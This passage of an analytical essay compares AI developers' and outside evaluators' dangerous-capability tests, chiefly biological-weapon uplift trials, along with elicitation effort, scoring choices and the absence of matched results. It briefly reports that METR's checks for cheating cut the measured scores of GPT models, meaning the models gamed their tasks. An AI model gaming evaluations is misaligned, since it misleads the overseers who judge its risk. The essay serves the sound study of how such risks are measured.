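These causes can cancel each other out. A developer that gets a 20% higher score from its model than an outsider can, and then understates the result by a sixth, will report the same figure as the outsider. So matching figures wouldn't show that the developer was unbiased.

### Developers' trials of written plans

Most tests for dangerous abilities give questions or tasks to the model alone. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, which makes it much closer to a school trial.

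Anthropic ran an uplift trial in 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the uplift was 1.70 times.

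Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to be sure and released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. A developer that wanted to avoid those protections could have cited its own threshold.

The trial was too small to show whether the uplift exceeded the lower threshold. If the "± 13%" that Anthropic gives with each average is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, with that threshold in the middle.

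Ho and Berg point out that the upper threshold, five times the comparison group's 25%, would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have more than quadrupled the comparison group's score, however dangerous it was.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a harder trial for Claude Mythos Preview, in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. The markers looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

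| Help available | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six who had only the internet, but nobody in any group wrote a complete one. The biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those who had used the older Opus 4.5. This could be chance, or it could be because the earlier group could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

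Anthropic also asked ten biologists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and called this an uplift trial too. But Anthropic's description doesn't mention a group that had only the internet. The markers had to judge how much the model had contributed, which is much less reliable than comparing two groups.

Few developers have published anything similar. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one by Meta for Llama 3.

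### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work, which is harder than writing a good plan for it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

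The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, so 150 people seemed enough. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

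The other results lean towards a modest benefit. On the core task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) AI help could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it. They added this analysis after seeing the low success rates, which makes it less trustworthy than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

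Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had access to AI models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more confident that the models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why the laboratory result is not a failed replication

Anthropic found a larger uplift (2.53) than Hong and colleagues did (1.42), but that gap isn't enough to show another developer effect, because an outside group has found an even larger uplift than Anthropic did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), most of them from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

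| | Anthropic, Opus 4 | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 to 10 per group | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Written plan | Laboratory tasks | Written and computer tasks |
| Time | Up to 2 days | 39 sessions of 4 hours | Up to 13 hours a task |
| Models | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Several companies' models, safety filters off | Several companies' models, safeguards on |
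| Comparison group | Basic internet resources | Internet, AI blocked | Internet, AI forbidden |
| Outcome | Share of marks | Finishing the tasks | Accuracy |
| Ratio | 2.53 | 0.79 for the core tasks, 1.42 for a typical task | 4.16 |

All three studies used models from around the middle of 2025, and Opus 4 was available in each. The studies differ most obviously in the kind of work they tested. People with AI did much better in both studies of written work, one run by a developer and one by outsiders.

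Laboratory studies have found little evidence of uplift, whoever ran them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's 2024 pilot, which had eight people do basic tasks and found no sign of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, with OpenAI's o1, that was too small for a statistically significant result. The pilots can't rule out a large benefit, but they don't support the idea that developers get bigger effects in the laboratory.

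Scoring also matters. Anthropic's markers gave partial credit, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome was all or nothing. Everyone in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical failure. If any one of those failures was enough to ruin a plan, both groups would have scored zero by the laboratory trial's standard, and the trial would have shown no uplift.

Ratios also depend on how well the comparison group does. If scores in Anthropic's trial were capped at 100%, its comparison group scored too high for the trial to produce Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 4.16. With a comparison group at 5%, the ratio could reach 20 under the same cap.

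Hong and colleagues' trial isn't fully independent either. The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI developers, helped fund it. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Forum, apparently this one. By Wolf's rule for school programmes, the trial counts as partly developer-funded, and its result was the least alarming of the three. The reversed incentive would lead us to expect this, but low success rates and an all-or-nothing outcome explain it well enough without any bias.

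Effects can also grow from one trial to the next because the models have improved. Anthropic mentions a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own, in which AI made no significant difference to written attack plans. Anthropic's later trial tested a far better model, whereas a later trial in education tests roughly the same programme as the earlier one. We can therefore learn little about the evaluators from the larger effect.

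### How hard each side tries

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. It matters more here than in most tests, because a tester who gives up early may declare a dangerous model safe.

OpenAI cites a test by AISI in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. If a developer used the larger budget and an outsider could afford only the smaller one, a 59% improvement would mean that the outsider's score was 37% lower than the developer's, close to the 41% drop in school programmes.

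More effort by testers can also lower a score, as METR's checks for cheating did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same kind of check cut METR's time-horizon estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

Anthropic gave Opus 4 search tools for knowledge tests, rewrote its instructions after failures and, when available, used a version trained not to refuse. But removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On one set of virology tasks, the ordinary Claude 4 models did better than the versions that didn't refuse.

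Whether a test scores the average attempt or the best one can matter just as much. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45. Counting only its best answer from 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. That makes sense when answers are hard to check, but an attacker who can test each attempt, as in most computer break-ins, benefits from the best one.

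In an uplift study, the participants do most of the elicitation, and they may not be good at it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped. However, a determined attacker would have longer to learn than the study's eight weeks.

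OpenAI now gives outside testers advice on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least one test with Codex, its own software for AI agents. This should reduce the developer's advantage, but it also makes outsiders rely on the developer to tell them what counts as a full effort.

### The missing pairs

The direct way to settle the argument would be to find models whose dangerous abilities both the developer and an outsider had measured with the same test. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that one company's model rarely had a known result on another company's test, apart from a few public benchmarks that models had mostly mastered. In two of the outside evaluations they mention, the evaluators didn't name the models, so nobody can match those results with the developers'.

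Sometimes only the developer or only an outside evaluator does the testing. Anthropic didn't test Opus 4 for nuclear risks itself. A US government agency evaluates Anthropic's models for these risks and shares only general findings with the company, which doesn't publish them. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes.

When both the developer and an outside group have tested a model, the comparison may be only a few words long. Anthropic's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5 describes METR's outside testing as "consistent with" one of Anthropic's own conclusions. That is some reassurance, but two testers can agree that a model falls below a threshold even when their scores differ by half. Such conclusions can also depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical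 or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

The closest thing to a matched pair of developer and outside evaluations involves Claude Opus 4 on long virology tasks. Anthropic developed its tasks with SecureBio and two other firms. Zhang and colleagues, several of them from SecureBio, tested the same model on tasks with almost the same name. Even if the tasks were identical, the scores would not be comparable. On one set of tasks, Anthropic reported a pass@5 score of 0.72, which normally means that at least one of five attempts succeeded on 72% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten attempts and counted every refusal as zero.

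That difference alone could produce a huge gap. If each attempt has a chance p of success and all the tasks are equally hard, then

chance of at least one success in five = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

For this to equal 0.72, p must be about 0.22. An outsider who averaged single attempts would report 22%, which is 69% lower, from the same model's same answers. If some tasks are much easier than others, the average would be higher than 22% and the gap smaller. In either case, the model would appear less dangerous in the outsider's evaluation.

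There is no set of paired figures for calculating shrinkage in tests of dangerous capabilities, and the few clues about its direction come mostly from differences in method.

### Do the tests support the conclusions?

Ho and Berg mainly object that outsiders can't judge most developers' tests. They found no published biological risk tests from four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). The others often left out how they had scored a test or how hard they had tried to elicit the ability being tested. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but the highest possible score on a test is unlikely to. They conclude that readers mostly have to trust what the developers say.

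They also doubt that written tests are good evidence of what an amateur could do in a laboratory, where manual skill and equipment matter. They think this evidence neither shows that AI models enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor rules it out. They therefore consider Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 largely justified.

Anthropic had conceded part of this in its report on Opus 4, where it described written trials as much weaker stand-ins for the real thing and said it had kept a similar threshold to be conservative. It withholds some results as too sensitive to publish, but shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. Three months after Ho and Berg's article, it defended the written trials as evidence that AI could plausibly help a non-expert, and pointed to the laboratory study it was helping to fund. Its report on Mythos Preview also gives the marking scheme's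 total of 96 points, the sort of detail that Ho and Berg had found missing a year earlier.

These answers address the secrecy better than the gap between results on paper and in practice. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a test of virology problems, on which human experts average 0.221, but the biologists who used it averaged more than four critical failures each. Hong and colleagues likewise conclude that good scores on biology benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

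Expert reviews disagree about whether the tests overestimate or underestimate risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst-case risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether evaluations of chemical and biological risks overestimate or underestimate them.

A test for dangerous capabilities can go wrong at two stages. Testers who fail to elicit an ability will underestimate what the model can do. The score can then overestimate the harm, because the model's ability may be of little use to a person who lacks the equipment or skill to apply it. Comparing developers' results with outsiders' can reveal errors at the first stage, but both groups may make the same mistake at the second.

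### What a paired test would have to hold fixed

In a fair comparison, the developer and the outside evaluator would test the exact same version of the model, with safeguards on for both or off for both. (Anthropic's uplift trials for Mythos Preview used an earlier version than the one it released.) Both would use the same tasks and time limit, and give the model the same budget and tools. They would also agree on how many attempts to allow, whether to report the best or the average, and how to count refusals and shortcuts. If people take part, both sides should recruit them from the same pool, train them equally and give the comparison groups the same internet access at the same date. Markers shouldn't know whose results they are marking, and both sides should promise in advance to publish.

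If both sides used the same set-up, the comparison would no longer capture the developer's advantage in elicitation, which may be the largest cause of any gap. To measure that advantage separately, each side could design its own set-up and then run both. If the developer's set-up produces the higher score no matter who runs it, the developer is better at eliciting the ability. If the developer reports less danger than the outsider with the same set-up, the developer's incentive to find less danger becomes a serious explanation.

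A laboratory trial is a poor place to start because it would need so many people. Suppose 6.6% of the comparison group succeed, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, and AI help doubles that rate in the outsider's trial but has no effect in the developer's. The two trials would need about 540 people in each of their four groups, or more than 2,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a disagreement.

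Automated tasks are far cheaper. With 400 of them and a success rate near 50%, two evaluators would have about the same chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap. The result would apply only to what the model can do by itself, but AISI and METR already run such tests on developers' models, so they could begin with the next release.
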